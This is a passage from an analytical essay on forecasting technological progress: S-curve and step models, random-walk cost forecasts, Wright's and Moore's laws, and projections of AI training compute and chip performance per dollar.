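A fairer test is to name the successor in advance. In 2002 Kurzweil expected three-dimensional computing to follow flat chips. The direction was a good guess, since flash makers now stack memory cells and HBM is a stack of DRAM chips, but three-dimensional computing has not yet produced the pace he predicted. Between 2006 and 2021, 32-bit GPU arithmetic per dollar doubled every 2.5 years, slower than the doubling time of about 1.5 years that Nordhaus's figures imply for the decades after 1940. Shorter number formats and tensor cores reduce the recent doubling time, but mostly through gains that developers can make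 only once.

### Tests on real technologies

S-curves can help with forecasting only if engineers recognise when a technology is close to its limit. Clayton Christensen's 1992 study of the disk-drive industry found that they often could not. Some manufacturers concluded that ferrite heads were near their limit and switched to thin-film heads. Others, notably Fujitsu and Hitachi, kept refining ferrite and reached densities well above those at which their rivals had switched. The companies that switched early gained no clear advantage.

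The same technology therefore levelled off at different densities for different companies. The companies may have caused part of the levelling off themselves, because a company that expects a limit moves its engineers to other work and the old technology then stops improving, so an S-curve for one company is poor evidence of a physical limit. The thermal limit of disks has a firmer physical basis, but most early estimates of it were still far too low.

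In 2005, Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis studied how performance changed over time in 14 technologies from four markets. In most of them, performance stayed flat for long periods and then rose sharply, sometimes more than once, rather than following a single S-curve. Some pairs of old and new technologies crossed several times and others never did, contrary to the expectation that a new technology starts behind the old one and overtakes it once. Flat LCD monitors, for example, passed the older cathode-ray tubes in resolution in 1996, fell behind again for a few years, and took the lead for good in 2001.

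In 2012 Sood and colleagues turned this into a forecasting model called Step And Wait (SAW). It treats progress as a series of sudden steps with flat periods in between, and predicts the size of the next step and the wait before it. Each prediction combines the technology's own history with the typical pattern for all the others. A technology with no history gets the typical values, and its own record counts for more as it accumulates steps. The model can also take account of when the technology appeared, how many others entered the market before it, how many it competes with, and the number and spacing of its past steps.

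They tested the model on 25 technologies from six markets, including lamps, car batteries, printers and data storage. The data recorded the performance of the best product on sale and covered 804 years, added up across the technologies. They held back the last five years, 2005 to 2009, fitted each model to the rest and compared its forecasts with what happened. The errors below are medians across technologies, in natural-log units. An error of 0.20 means a forecast was typically off by a factor of 1.2, and 0.45 means a factor of 1.6.

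| Model | Assumed path | Error from past performance only | Error with market data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exponential (Moore, Kryder) | Steady growth | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Logistic | S-curve | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Bass | S-curve | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Gompertz | S-curve | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Gupta | Irregular steps | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Tobit II | Irregular steps | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| SAW | Irregular steps | 0.20 | 0.13 |
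| No change | Flat | 0.24 | |

(The Bass model comes from research on how new products spread among buyers, Gompertz from a nineteenth-century formula for human mortality, and Gupta from a model of when shoppers buy things.)

SAW had the lowest median error, though it was best or tied for best on only 10 of the 25 technologies. More surprisingly, predicting no improvement for five years beat the exponential and all three S-curves, with or without market data, probably because many of these technologies barely improved. SAW's average wait between steps was nearly 20 years for incandescent lamps.

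Predicting no change would work poorly for a fast-moving technology. Magnetic storage improved every 1.25 years on average, by about 0.28 log units a year. At that rate, a no-change forecast would miss by an average of 0.84 log units over five years, or a factor of 2.3. The exponential model with market data missed by 0.32, a factor of 1.4, and SAW did slightly better, at 0.26. The study is good evidence against assuming that an arbitrary technology grows exponentially, but much weaker evidence against extrapolating the growth of a technology with a long record of rapid improvement.

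Sood and colleagues conclude that neither Moore's law nor Kryder's law holds even for magnetic storage, which took 28 months to double. But they tested Kryder's law with a doubling time of 13 months, which Kryder's own profile does not support. Their 28-month figure is not far from the profile's long-run figures.

Across the study's whole sample, newer technologies improved faster, with larger steps and shorter waits between them. Within a single market the pattern is less clear. LEDs doubled in efficiency about every eight years, while older kinds of lamp took several decades. But in data storage the oldest technology improved fastest. SAW's figures imply a doubling every 2.5 years for magnetic storage, against 3.5 to 5.8 years for the optical, magneto-optical, holographic and semiconductor storage that came later. After allowing for the date of introduction, later entrants to a market took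 smaller steps. A successor can therefore replace an older technology without improving faster, because it starts from a better position or has a higher limit.

### Jumps and changes of slope

A new technology can multiply performance once, or it can raise the rate at which performance grows. On a logarithmic plot, a one-time gain moves the line up and leaves its slope alone, while faster growth makes the line steeper. One equation allows for both:

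ln y = α + βt + δI + γ(t − τ)I

τ is the date when the new technology arrives, and I is 0 before that date and 1 after it. At τ, performance jumps by a factor of e^δ and the slope changes from β to β + γ. Nagy and colleagues' breakpoint equation has γ but no δ, so it does not allow for a jump.

A simpler check is to fit a line to the years before the new technology, extend it, and divide actual performance by the value on the extended line. This ratio rises and then stays constant if performance made a one-time jump, but keeps growing if the trend became steeper.

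Suppose performance grows by 41% a year and a new technology triples it without changing the growth rate. Performance then stays at three times what the old trend would have given, a lead worth about 3.2 years of ordinary progress. If the technology instead raises growth to 60% a year, the ratio to the old trend is only 1.5 after three years, but it passes three in the ninth year and keeps rising. A one-time jump therefore looks more impressive early on, although the faster growth rate eventually matters far more.

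A one-time jump is easily mistaken for faster growth. Measured over five years that include the threefold jump, growth averages 76% a year, although the underlying rate stayed at 41%. Comparing growth rates before and after the transition, with the transition itself left out, avoids this error. The comparison needs data from several product generations after the change, especially when a new technology spreads slowly through a product range and one jump takes years to complete.

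### Magnetoresistive heads, HAMR, tensor cores and HBM

The figures for disks, tensor cores and memory bandwidth allow a rough version of this comparison:

| Technology and measure | Growth per year before | Jump on arrival | Growth per year after | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MR heads: disk density | 25–30% (1971–1990) | None apparent | 60% to about 1997, then about 100% to 2001 | Faster growth for about 11 years |
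| HAMR: capacity per platter | 12% (2014–2026) | About 1.1× | 14% (planned, to late 2027) | No clear change yet |
| Tensor cores: 16-bit speed | 29–35% (ordinary cores, 32-bit) | More than 6× | 33–44% (2017–2025) | Mostly a one-time jump |
| HBM: memory bandwidth | About 12% (2008–2016) | 2.2× | 24–35% (2016–2024) | A jump and faster growth |

**MR heads** are the clearest case of a change in growth rate, though they were not its only cause. Disk density rose about 100-fold between 1990 and 2000, from 100 million to 10 billion bits per square inch. At the old rate of 30% a year it would have risen 14-fold, so by 2000 it was about seven times as high as the earlier trend implied. Growth fell back to 30% to 40% a year after 2001. Density stayed above the earlier trend, but the faster growth lasted only about a decade.

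It is too early to test **HAMR** properly. The figure of 1.1 compares Western Digital's planned 44-terabyte drive with the 40 terabytes the company expected from older methods, and the growth rate after HAMR's introduction is based on Seagate's plans. The "before" period also includes the first HAMR drives. Still, a change as large as the one in the 1990s would probably be visible in the plans by now.

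The growth rate measured for tensor cores depends heavily on the choice of endpoints. Nvidia's best 16-bit speed grew by 44% a year from 2017 to 2025, but counting only one of the two dies in its latest chips gives 33%. The first figure suggests a modest acceleration, but the earlier rate is not quite comparable, since it comes from 32-bit speeds across many GPUs and its period partly overlaps with the later one. The slope may have changed slightly, but this is far less certain than the sixfold jump.

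HBM raised bandwidth 2.2-fold at first and also sped up its later growth, to 11-fold in eight years, or 35% a year. Counting only one of Blackwell's two dies lowers that growth to 24% a year, still twice the earlier rate. The earlier rate is a rough estimate because it starts from a gaming card. But in a comparison covering the same years, bandwidth also grew about 14 percentage points a year faster on Nvidia's data-centre GPUs with HBM than on those with graphics memory.

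High-bandwidth memory (HBM) sped up growth in GPU memory bandwidth far more than growth in bandwidth per dollar, because GPU prices also rose.

MR heads and HBM each removed the main obstacle to improving the measured quantity and left engineers with several ways to improve it further. Disk makers could shrink the new read sensor, then replace it with a more sensitive giant magnetoresistive one. They were also still a decade away from the thermal limit. Memory makers could speed up HBM's connections, and GPU designers could fit more stacks around a processor.

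Tensor cores had less room for further gains. In Nvidia's example, they cut overhead from about 95% of a calculation's energy to about 21% in one step, so eliminating the rest could save at most about a fifth of the energy still used.

This explanation rests on two cases out of four, or three out of five counting the arrival of electronic computers in the 1940s. All of them are well known because they succeeded, and in both hardware cases the industry was also receiving heavy investment. HAMR will be a useful further case because it also removes the main obstacle, and Seagate's roadmap goes from 4.4 to 10 terabytes per platter. If growth stays near 14% a year meanwhile, then room for improvement is not enough to speed up a trend.

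## How far exponential rules hold across technologies

Many technologies outside computing improve roughly exponentially, but their rates differ enormously, and few improve as fast as computer hardware. A technology's past rate predicts its future rate on average, though a ten-year forecast for a fast technology can easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

The broadest test comes from Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, who assembled yearly costs for 66 technologies, from transistors to beer. For each one they calculated the drift, which is the average yearly change in the natural logarithm of the cost, and the volatility, which is the typical size of departures from that average. A drift of −0.58 multiplies the price by e^−0.58 = 0.56 each year, a fall of 44%. In the table, the doubling time is for the amount that a dollar buys:

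| Technology | Years of data | Drift | Price change per year | Doubling time (years) | Volatility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DNA sequencing | 13 | −0.84 | −57% | 0.8 | 0.83 |
| Hard disks | 20 | −0.58 | −44% | 1.2 | 0.32 |
| Transistors | 38 | −0.50 | −39% | 1.4 | 0.24 |
| DRAM | 37 | −0.45 | −36% | 1.5 | 0.38 |
| Laser diodes | 13 | −0.36 | −30% | 1.9 | 0.29 |
| Polyester fibre | 13 | −0.12 | −11% | 5.8 | 0.10 |
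| Solar panels | 34 | −0.10 | −10% | 6.9 | 0.15 |
| Polystyrene | 26 | −0.06 | −6% | 12 | 0.09 |
| Aluminium | 40 | −0.02 | −2% | 35 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear electricity | 20 | +0.13 | +14% | none | 0.22 |

Only the technologies in the top five rows have a drift faster than −0.12 in the data. Most of the rest are chemicals, with drifts between about −0.02 and −0.12. Among the 53 technologies that improved significantly, the median drift is about −0.07. At that rate, a dollar buys twice as much every ten years. Someone who assumed a two-year doubling time for a typical technology would overestimate its progress over a decade by a factor of 16.

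The evidence that these paths are exponential is weaker than the evidence that their rates differ. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, fitted exponentials to 62 technologies, and the fits ranged from very good to rather poor. Many of Farmer and Lafond's series have only 15 or 20 points, and the early part of an S-curve also looks exponential. Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, nevertheless treat a constant rate for each technology as a general law.

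An exponential rule that fits past data well can still stop holding. According to a textbook passage quoted in MIRI's *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* (2014), the capacity of new DRAM chips doubled every 1.5 years for two decades, but only once between 2006 and 2010.

### Which technologies get into the data

Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 of the 66 technologies because their costs showed no statistically significant fall. These included crude oil, petrol, cane sugar, US maize and nuclear electricity. Brazilian ethanol got about 5% cheaper a year on average, but too erratically to pass the test.

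Dropping the technologies that failed the significance test is reasonable in a study of improving technologies, but it probably makes the forecasts look more accurate than they otherwise would. The test used each technology's whole record, including the later years that the forecasts were supposed to predict, so a forecaster in the middle of the record could not have known which technologies would pass.

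Selection also affected which technologies entered the database. Nagy and colleagues included whatever they could find with at least ten years of continuous cost and production figures in a consistent unit. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, warn of a "strong sample bias" because the series come from published examples of falling costs. The data for many of the chemicals come from a single 1972 book by the Boston Consulting Group. People rarely publish charts of products that didn't get cheaper, and a technology that disappears after five years can't meet the ten-year minimum.

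So the share of technologies that improved, 53 of 66 or 80%, is not an estimate of how common improvement is. Farmer and Lafond mention work on another sample, of more than a hundred minerals, in which no price changed by as much as a factor of ten over a century. Adjusted for inflation, coal cost about the same in the early 2010s as in 1890.

A price series also understates improvement when the product itself gets much better, as televisions have. Farmer and Lafond could not correct for this without discarding most of their data.

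### A random walk with drift

The usual way to fit Moore's law is to draw a straight line through the logarithms of past prices. This treats each departure from the line as temporary. Farmer and Lafond instead use a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the logarithm of the price, μ is the drift, and n is a random shock whose typical size is the volatility K. Each year's price starts from last year's price, not from a trend line.

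If a factory fire leaves the price 20% above its trend, a fitted line predicts that the price will return to the trend next year. The random walk predicts that the price will fall at the usual rate from its new, higher level, so every later price is 20% higher than it would have been without the fire, and shocks accumulate. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially over short periods.

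The model also changes how to estimate the trend. The average yearly change equals the last value minus the first, divided by the number of years, because the values in between cancel out. Those values add no information about the drift if departures from the trend are permanent, although the two endpoints alone would be a poor basis for estimating it if departures were temporary.

A forecast τ years ahead can go wrong because of future shocks or because the estimated drift is wrong. The variances of independent shocks add up, so τ years of shocks contribute τK². A drift estimated from m yearly changes has a variance of K²/m. The forecast multiplies the drift by τ, which multiplies its variance by τ² and contributes τ²K²/m. Together:

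variance of the error = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

At first the forecast error grows with the square root of time, as in any random walk. Later the error in the estimated drift matters more, and the forecast error grows almost in proportion to time. Random variation and the drift error contribute equally when the forecast horizon, τ, equals the length of the past data, m.

For hard disks, K is 0.32 and the 20 yearly prices give 19 changes. Ten years ahead, the term in brackets is 10 + 100/19 = 15.3, so the standard error is 0.32 × √15.3 = 1.25. The central forecast is that the logarithm of the price will fall by 10 × 0.58 = 5.8, so the price should fall by a factor of e^5.8, or about 330.

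A 95% range extends 2.10 standard errors, or 2.63, either side of the central forecast. The multiplier is 2.10 instead of the usual 1.96 because K is estimated from only 19 changes. The logarithm should fall by between 3.17 and 8.43, which means the price should fall by a factor of between 24 and 4,600. If a terabyte costs $100 today, the central forecast for its price in ten years is 30 cents, with a range of 2 cents to $4.

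### Checking the errors against history

Farmer and Lafond tested the model with hindcasts, which are forecasts that use only the data available at some past date. For each technology they took every run of five yearly changes, estimated the drift and volatility, and forecast all the later years in the record, up to 20 years ahead. This produced 6,391 forecasts. They divided each error by the technology's volatility so that they could compare errors across technologies as different as polystyrene and DRAM.

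The errors grew with time in roughly the way the formula predicts, but they were too large. The average squared error was about twice what independent shocks would produce. Farmer and Lafond's remedy was to let part of each shock carry over into the next year:

y(t) − y(t − 1) = μ + v(t) + θv(t − 1)

With a positive θ, a year of unusually slow progress tends to lead to another slow year. The shocks then cancel less often, and the variance of the error becomes

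K² × [(1 + 2θ(m − 1)/m + θ²) × (τ + τ²/m) − 2θ] / (1 + θ²)

A θ of 0.63 matched the observed errors at almost every horizon. This value is not very secure, because averaging estimates from the individual series gives only 0.25, and Farmer and Lafond chose 0.63 precisely because it fitted. With it, the multiplier for disks rises from 15.3 to 27.4 and the standard error from 1.25 to 1.68. The central forecast is still 330-fold, but the 95% range widens to between 10-fold and 11,000-fold. (The disk series on its own gives a θ of −0.15, which would have narrowed the range, though 19 changes are too few to estimate θ reliably.)

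Using more past data made the forecasts better, up to 16 years, the longest window tested in detail. This is fairly good evidence that rates of progress are usually stable, because old data would make forecasts worse if the rates changed often. At long horizons, actual progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast, but up to 11 years ahead this difference could be due to chance.

Other tests have also given mixed results. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of such methods, describes a forecast that fitted Moore's law to transistor counts from 1970 to 2014. All the actual counts up to 2018 fell inside its predicted range. The review also describes a 2021 comparison of forecasts for six energy technologies, in which both experts and trend models tended to underestimate how fast costs would fall. So any reason to forecast slower progress than the trend implies has to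 come from the particular technology.

### The disk forecast and what happened

Farmer and Lafond's table does not give dates for the disk series, but the series' drift is the same as the 44% annual fall that Friese and colleagues measured from 1996 to 2008. IBM's industry prices for 2008 to 2016, and the price of about $27 a terabyte in 2020, are then a test of whether that rate continued.

| Period | Central forecast | 95% range, independent shocks | 95% range, θ = 0.63 | Actual price fall |
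| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2008–2016 | 104-fold | 11- to 1,000-fold | 5- to 2,100-fold | 7-fold |
| 2010–2020 | 330-fold | 24- to 4,600-fold | 10- to 11,000-fold | 3.7-fold |

The wider range of the forecast from 2008 just includes the actual price. Both ranges of the forecast from 2010 miss it, and the central forecast is too optimistic by a factor of about 90. Adjusting for inflation increases the actual price drops, but only to about 8-fold and 4.4-fold. Even with θ at 0.63, a result as bad as the one for the 2010 forecast had only about a 1 in 100 chance under the model.

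This does not refute the model, because a correct 95% range should miss about one time in twenty, and disks are an unfair test case because their slowdown is already well known. Farmer and Lafond acknowledge that trends sometimes break, but argue that the breaks are not large or frequent enough to make forecasting useless. However, the model's probabilities are averages over many technologies, and it uses only past prices. In 2010 engineers also knew that disks were close to the thermal limit. Anyone who knew this should have given a result this slow a probability much higher than 1%.

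### Faster technologies are harder to predict

Volatility (K) rises with the speed of improvement. Farmer and Lafond's best linear fit is K = 0.02 + 0.76 × (speed of improvement), where the speed is the drift without its minus sign. The fit explains 87% of the variation in K. They knew of no prior reason to expect this relationship. They suggest that investors in technology may face the usual trade-off between risk and return, or that rapid improvement may amplify fluctuations.

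Part of the relationship probably comes from the selection described above. A slow technology has to be steady to pass the significance test. With 16 yearly changes, a technology that improves by 2% a year passes only if its volatility is below about 0.06. Technologies that were both slow and erratic were therefore missing from the fit. But selection cannot explain why none of the fast technologies was steady.

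It is safe to predict that fast-improving technologies will improve greatly, but hard to predict by how much. With slow ones, it can be uncertain whether they will improve at all. For solar panels, the formula with independent shocks gives a central forecast of a 2.7-fold price fall over ten years, with a 95% range from an 8-fold fall to a rise of about 10%. The range for disks is far wider, but even its pessimistic end is a 24-fold fall.

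### Progress with time or with production

Moore's law, in its general form, makes cost depend on the date. Theodore Wright, who studied the cost of building aircraft in 1936, proposed that it depends on experience. Under Wright's law, cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production, the total number of units ever made, doubles:

cost = a × (cumulative production)^(−ω)

A typical published figure is a 20% fall per doubling (ω = 0.32). Lafond and colleagues estimate a 23% fall for solar panels (ω = 0.38) and a 47% fall for hard disks (ω = 0.91). *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) gives Ford's Model T as an example of a product whose cost followed Wright's law quite well.

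The two laws have different implications for a government buying solar panels. If cost depends on production, large early purchases lower future prices, but if it depends only on the date, those purchases have no effect on prices.

Nagy and colleagues used hindcasts to compare both laws with several alternatives. Wright's law forecast best, but Moore's law did almost as well. The differences between the laws were only about a tenth as large as the differences between technologies. A rule based on annual instead of cumulative production did worse at short horizons, which suggests that accumulated experience matters as well as the scale of production. A formula that combined time and cumulative production fitted past data well but forecast so badly that the researchers left it out of the final comparison.

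Moore's law and Wright's law perform alike because production tends to grow exponentially. If cumulative production grows as e^(rt), Wright's law becomes cost = a × e^(−ωrt), which is Moore's law with a drift of −ωr. The engineer Devendra Sahal pointed this out in 1979. For solar panels, ω is 0.380 and r is 0.318, which gives a drift of −0.121 and matches the measured drift. For DRAM, the calculated drift is −0.43 and the measured drift is −0.45.

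Erratic production would make the two laws easier to tell apart, but adding up production over a product's whole history smooths out most of the variation. Lafond and colleagues show that if annual production grows at a rate g with volatility σ, the volatility of cumulative production is approximately σ × √tanh(g/2). If production grows by about 10% a year and this growth typically varies by 10 percentage points, the growth of cumulative production varies by only about 2.2 points. On a chart, cumulative production is therefore hard to distinguish from the passing of time.

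Their own test covered 51 technologies and gave Wright's law a considerable advantage, because its forecasts used the production that actually followed, which a real forecaster would have to predict. Even so, Wright's law beat Moore's law only slightly.

A sudden change in production is more informative. Singh and colleagues cite a 2020 study of military products in World War II, when output rose abruptly. The study found that experience and a time trend independent of production contributed about equally to the fall in costs.

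Hard disks provide another case, because their production growth slowed sharply after 2010. In Lafond and colleagues' series, production grew by about 80% a year. IBM's figures imply that the industry shipped about 330 exabytes in 2010 (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes) and 690 in 2016, growth of only 13% a year. If production grew at the earlier rate until 2010, cumulative production rose about fivefold between 2010 and 2016. Wright's law then predicts that prices would fall by a factor of 5^0.91, or a little over 4. Moore's law at the old drift predicts a factor of 32, and the actual factor was 2.6.

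Wright's law does far better here, but this is weak evidence that production drives cost. Customers may instead have bought fewer gigabytes because prices stopped falling so quickly. The same problem affects most data on Wright's law, since cheaper products sell more.

### Why some technologies improve faster than others

One explanation is that some technologies, such as transistors and disks, benefit from being made smaller. Shrinking them improves several things at once, and engineers can keep doing it until they reach a physical limit.

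A coal power station has much less room to improve. It typically turns about a third of its fuel's energy into electricity, so even a very large improvement, to two thirds, would only double its output. Farmer and Lafond point out that solar panels make that much progress in about seven and a half years. Fuel is also about 40% of the cost of coal power, and the price of coal has no long-term downward trend.

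Another explanation is that some designs are easier to change one part at a time. McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, model a product as a set of components, each with its own cost. A change to any component forces changes in others, so that d components change together. Progress happens by trial and error:

1. Pick a component at random.
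2. Give it and the components that depend on it new random costs.
3. Keep the changes only if the combined cost of those components goes down.

Suppose a single independent component has a cost c between 0 and 1, and all new costs in that range are equally likely. A new version is cheaper with probability c, and a cheaper version saves c/2 on average. The expected saving per attempt is therefore c²/2, so progress slows as the cost falls. After many attempts, the cost is inversely proportional to the number of attempts.

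When d components have to change together, their combined new cost must be low, which is much less likely than finding a low cost for one component alone. At cost c, the chance of success is proportional to c^d, so the cost falls only as (number of attempts)^(−1/d). Cutting the cost tenfold takes about ten times as many attempts if components are independent, but a thousand times as many if each change affects three.

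If the number of attempts is proportional to cumulative production, this is Wright's law. In general, ω = 1/(γd), where γ measures how hard it is to find a cheaper version of one component. With γ = 1 and d = 3, cost falls by 21% each time cumulative production doubles, close to the typical published figure. The total number of components does not affect the long-run rate.

In a real product, some components affect more parts than others do. The component that improves most slowly eventually accounts for most of the cost and determines how fast the whole product improves. If there is only one bottleneck, the model produces costs that stay flat for long periods and occasionally drop sharply. If several components are equally slow, their irregularities average out and progress is steady.

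The model fits hard disks poorly. If γ is 1, their ω of 0.91 would require a d of about 1.1, meaning that the parts barely affect each other. But the basic recipe for raising density requires shrinking all the main parts together. The poor fit may be because disk engineers had this recipe to follow and so were not searching at random. It is also possible, but less likely, that better versions of each part were unusually easy to find.

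*Artifact interactions retard technological improvement* (Basnet and Magee, 2017) combines both explanations in one formula. A technology's rate of improvement is K × A/d, where K is now the growth rate of useful ideas in all of science and engineering, A measures how much the technology gains from changes in scale, and d again measures the dependence between parts. Basnet and Magee draw on Daniel Whitney's comparison of chips with machines such as jet engines. Chips handle information at very low power, so designers can prevent one part from disturbing the next. High-power machines produce heat and other side effects in proportion to their power, and their parts often have to do several jobs to save weight.

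Basnet and Magee tested whether dependence between parts slows progress, using 27 technologies with measured improvement rates of 3% to 65% a year. They searched about 100 highly cited patents for each technology and counted six words or word stems that tend to signal conflicts between parts, such as "prevent", "fail" and "overcome". Technologies with fewer of these words improved faster. The correlation between the improvement rate and the inverse of the word count was 0.56, which explains a little under a third of the variation.

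The result supports the theory, but word counts are a crude measure. Aircraft had the highest count, which is plausible, but MRI and CT scanners had some of the lowest even though they are complicated machines. Patent lawyers' habits may also differ between industries.

### Predicting rates from patents

Researchers can also use patents to forecast improvement in technologies without a long price history. Benson and Magee (2015), in *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data*, compared the improvement rates of 28 technologies with ten properties of their patents. The best predictor was the average number of citations each patent received from later patents within three years of publication, which had a correlation of 0.76 with the improvement rate. Neither the number of patents in a field, a rough measure of effort, nor the share of citations to scientific papers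 had a statistically significant relationship with the rate.

Benson and Magee suggest that frequent early citations and fast progress both result from a field producing important inventions and using new knowledge quickly. Engineers may also patent and cite more quickly in a field that is already improving fast. Either way, the citations do not themselves cause the progress, so the measure may help with prediction but would be useless as a policy target.

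Triulzi, Magee and a colleague later found a better predictor: how central a technology's patents are in the whole citation network. Singh and colleagues used it to estimate improvement rates for 1,757 fields that together cover 97% of US patents. The rates run from 1.9% a year for mechanical hair and wrinkle removal to 228.8% for some network-management software, and most of the fastest-improving fields are in software.

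The extreme estimates deserve little confidence, because Singh and colleagues calibrated the method on 30 technologies whose patents make up less than 15% of the total. They also note that some large fields, including software, have few or no long-run performance measurements, so nobody can check the fastest estimates directly. The slower estimates for physical products are probably more useful, since these products resemble the technologies used for calibration. But the method assigns each field one constant rate, so it cannot represent a slowdown like the one in hard disks after 2010.

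## Extrapolating the trends in AI hardware

The computing power that developers use to train the largest AI models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. On a logarithmic scale, better value for money from chips explains only about a quarter of that growth. Developers got most of the rest by buying more chips and running them for longer. Spending and training time have their own limits, so a forecast of computing power should treat them separately from improvements in the chips.

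### Hardware and spending

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, last updated in November 2026, gives its growth rate along with those of two related quantities:

| Quantity | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time | Base-10 logarithm of yearly growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training compute of leading language models | Since 2020 | 5× | 5.2 months | 0.70 |
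| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter | Since 2024 | 2.5× | 9 months | 0.40 |
| Performance per dollar of AI chips | Since 2023 | 1.49× | 1.7 years | 0.17 |

Growth factors multiply, so their logarithms add. The base-10 logarithm of 1.49 is 0.17, which is about 25% of 0.70, the logarithm of 5. The remaining factor is 5/1.49, or 3.4 a year, close to the 3.5-fold annual rise in training costs that Epoch AI reports.

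Those costs rise because developers use more chips, pay more for each one and run them for longer. For training runs since 2018, Epoch AI estimates that the speed of each chip grew 1.41-fold a year, the number of chips 1.69-fold and training time 1.53-fold. Again on a logarithmic scale, these account for about 27%, 40% and 33% of their combined growth. Developers may also have used a slightly larger fraction of each chip's peak speed every year, but only 22 models had data on this.

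OpenAI's growth looks similar. The power capacity of its data centres tripled in both 2024 and 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power has grown about fourfold a year. More efficient hardware therefore contributed a factor of about 1.33 a year, or a fifth of the total growth.

The figure of one quarter is rough because the three growth rates cover different periods, and the choice of period matters a lot. In the quarterly data behind the performance-per-dollar estimate, spending on AI chips rose sixfold between the first quarters of 2023 and 2024, while performance per dollar rose by about 3%. From then until the end of 2025, spending grew about 76% a year and performance per dollar about 67%. Performance per dollar therefore accounts for almost none of the growth in computing power sold in the first period and nearly half of it in the second.

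The units differ too. Epoch AI counts chip sales in 8-bit operations, but multiplies speed by the number of bits when it calculates performance per dollar. Training compute is a plain count of operations in whatever format the developer chose.

The measured growth rate of chip capacity also depends on the starting date. Quarterly sales grew about sixfold in 2023 and 2.5-fold a year after that. Epoch AI estimates that the total capacity of all existing AI chips has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The capacity of Nvidia's chips alone has grown 2.3-fold a year since 2019. Epoch AI sees signs that sales growth has slowed further since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's 2026 Rubin chips go on sale.

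### Limits on training time and spending

Training time will probably stop growing first. A developer who wants the best model by a certain date can start early and train for longer, or wait for better chips and algorithms. Suppose these improve at a continuous rate g. A run that lasts L years and ends on a fixed date achieves an amount of useful training proportional to

L × e^(−gL)

which is largest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year and hardware per dollar 1.35-fold. Then g = ln(3 × 1.35) = 1.40, and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. At the current growth in training time of 1.4-fold a year, the longest runs would reach that length in about May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. This is a softer limit than it looks, because a developer can add new chips during a run. But the incentive to keep runs under about nine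 months is real.

Money is a larger constraint. Costs that grow 3.5-fold a year rise 150-fold in four years, so a $1 billion training run would become a $150 billion one. *Data centres* are the main expense. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, by June 2026 the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations within months. After that, they would have to borrow, sell shares or use up savings to keep building. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) calculates that if past trends continued, the leading system of 2030 would need 2 million chips, $200 billion of hardware and 9 gigawatts of power. The largest data centres today use roughly one gigawatt.

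The supply of chips limits the industry as a whole. If the largest training run grows fivefold a year and chip sales grow 2.5-fold, the run's share of new capacity doubles every year. At that rate, its share would rise from 5% to 100% in a little over four years. OpenAI was able to grow faster than the industry in 2025 because other companies still owned most of the chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* found that memory and the packaging that joins it to the processor limited chip production that year, while the supply of processor dies did not.

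The table shows how much these limits could matter over four years:

| Assumption | Growth of the largest training run per year | Growth over four years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All current trends continue | 5× | 625× |
| Training time stops growing | 3.6× | 160× |
| The run also keeps a constant share of new chip capacity | 2.5× | 39× |
| Budgets stay constant and only performance per dollar improves | 1.49× | 4.9× |

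The gap between the first and last rows is far larger than any plausible error in the hardware trend, so anyone forecasting training compute should put more effort into projecting budgets than into projecting chip performance.

Delays during training limit how large a training run can be, whatever the budget. Training steps must happen in order, and each takes some minimum time for data to pass through the model and between chips. Developers can process more data in each step, but beyond a certain amount this hardly helps the model learn. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that these delays would start to cap training runs at around 3 × 10³⁰ operations. That is 6,000 times Epoch AI's figure of 5 × 10²⁶ for the 2025 model Grok 4, or between five and six years of growth at the current rate.

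Gigawatt-scale data centres take about two years to build, so most of those that will open by 2028 are already under way, which makes the next year or two easier to forecast. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The current record is equivalent to 1.5 million H100s, and Meta plans a site equivalent to 3.7 million by January 2028. Growth at the same rate would require about 6 million by then, so the record will grow more slowly unless another company opens a larger site.

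### Four years of performance per dollar

If performance per dollar grows 49% a year, it rises by a factor of 1.49⁴ = 4.9 in four years. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the growth rate, 36% to 66%, gives a factor of 3.4 to 7.6.

That range is too narrow for a forecast. Epoch AI calculated it by resampling the twelve quarters from 2023 to 2025 and fitting a new line each time. This measures how much the slope depends on which quarters are in the sample, but it does not allow for a change in the trend itself. Resampling also treats each quarter as separate evidence, although most of the growth came from the only major change of generation in the period, from the H100 to Blackwell.

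The random-walk model of Farmer and Lafond gives a wider range because it includes future shocks as well as error in the estimated trend. Across the technologies they studied, an improvement rate of 49% a year corresponds to a volatility of about 0.32. Epoch AI's data are consistent with that, since average performance per dollar rose by 23% from 2023 to 2024 and by 91% the following year. With only three years of data, the model's 90% range for a four-year forecast runs from no improvement to a 25-fold gain.

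A longer record narrows the range. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 16-bit speed a dollar buys grew 41% a year from 2007 to 2025. The same calculation with that rate and 18 years of data gives a central forecast of 3.9 and a range of 1.4 to 11. This range is more reasonable for general use, but it is still optimistic in one respect, because the 18 years include the arrival of tensor cores, which was mostly a one-time jump.

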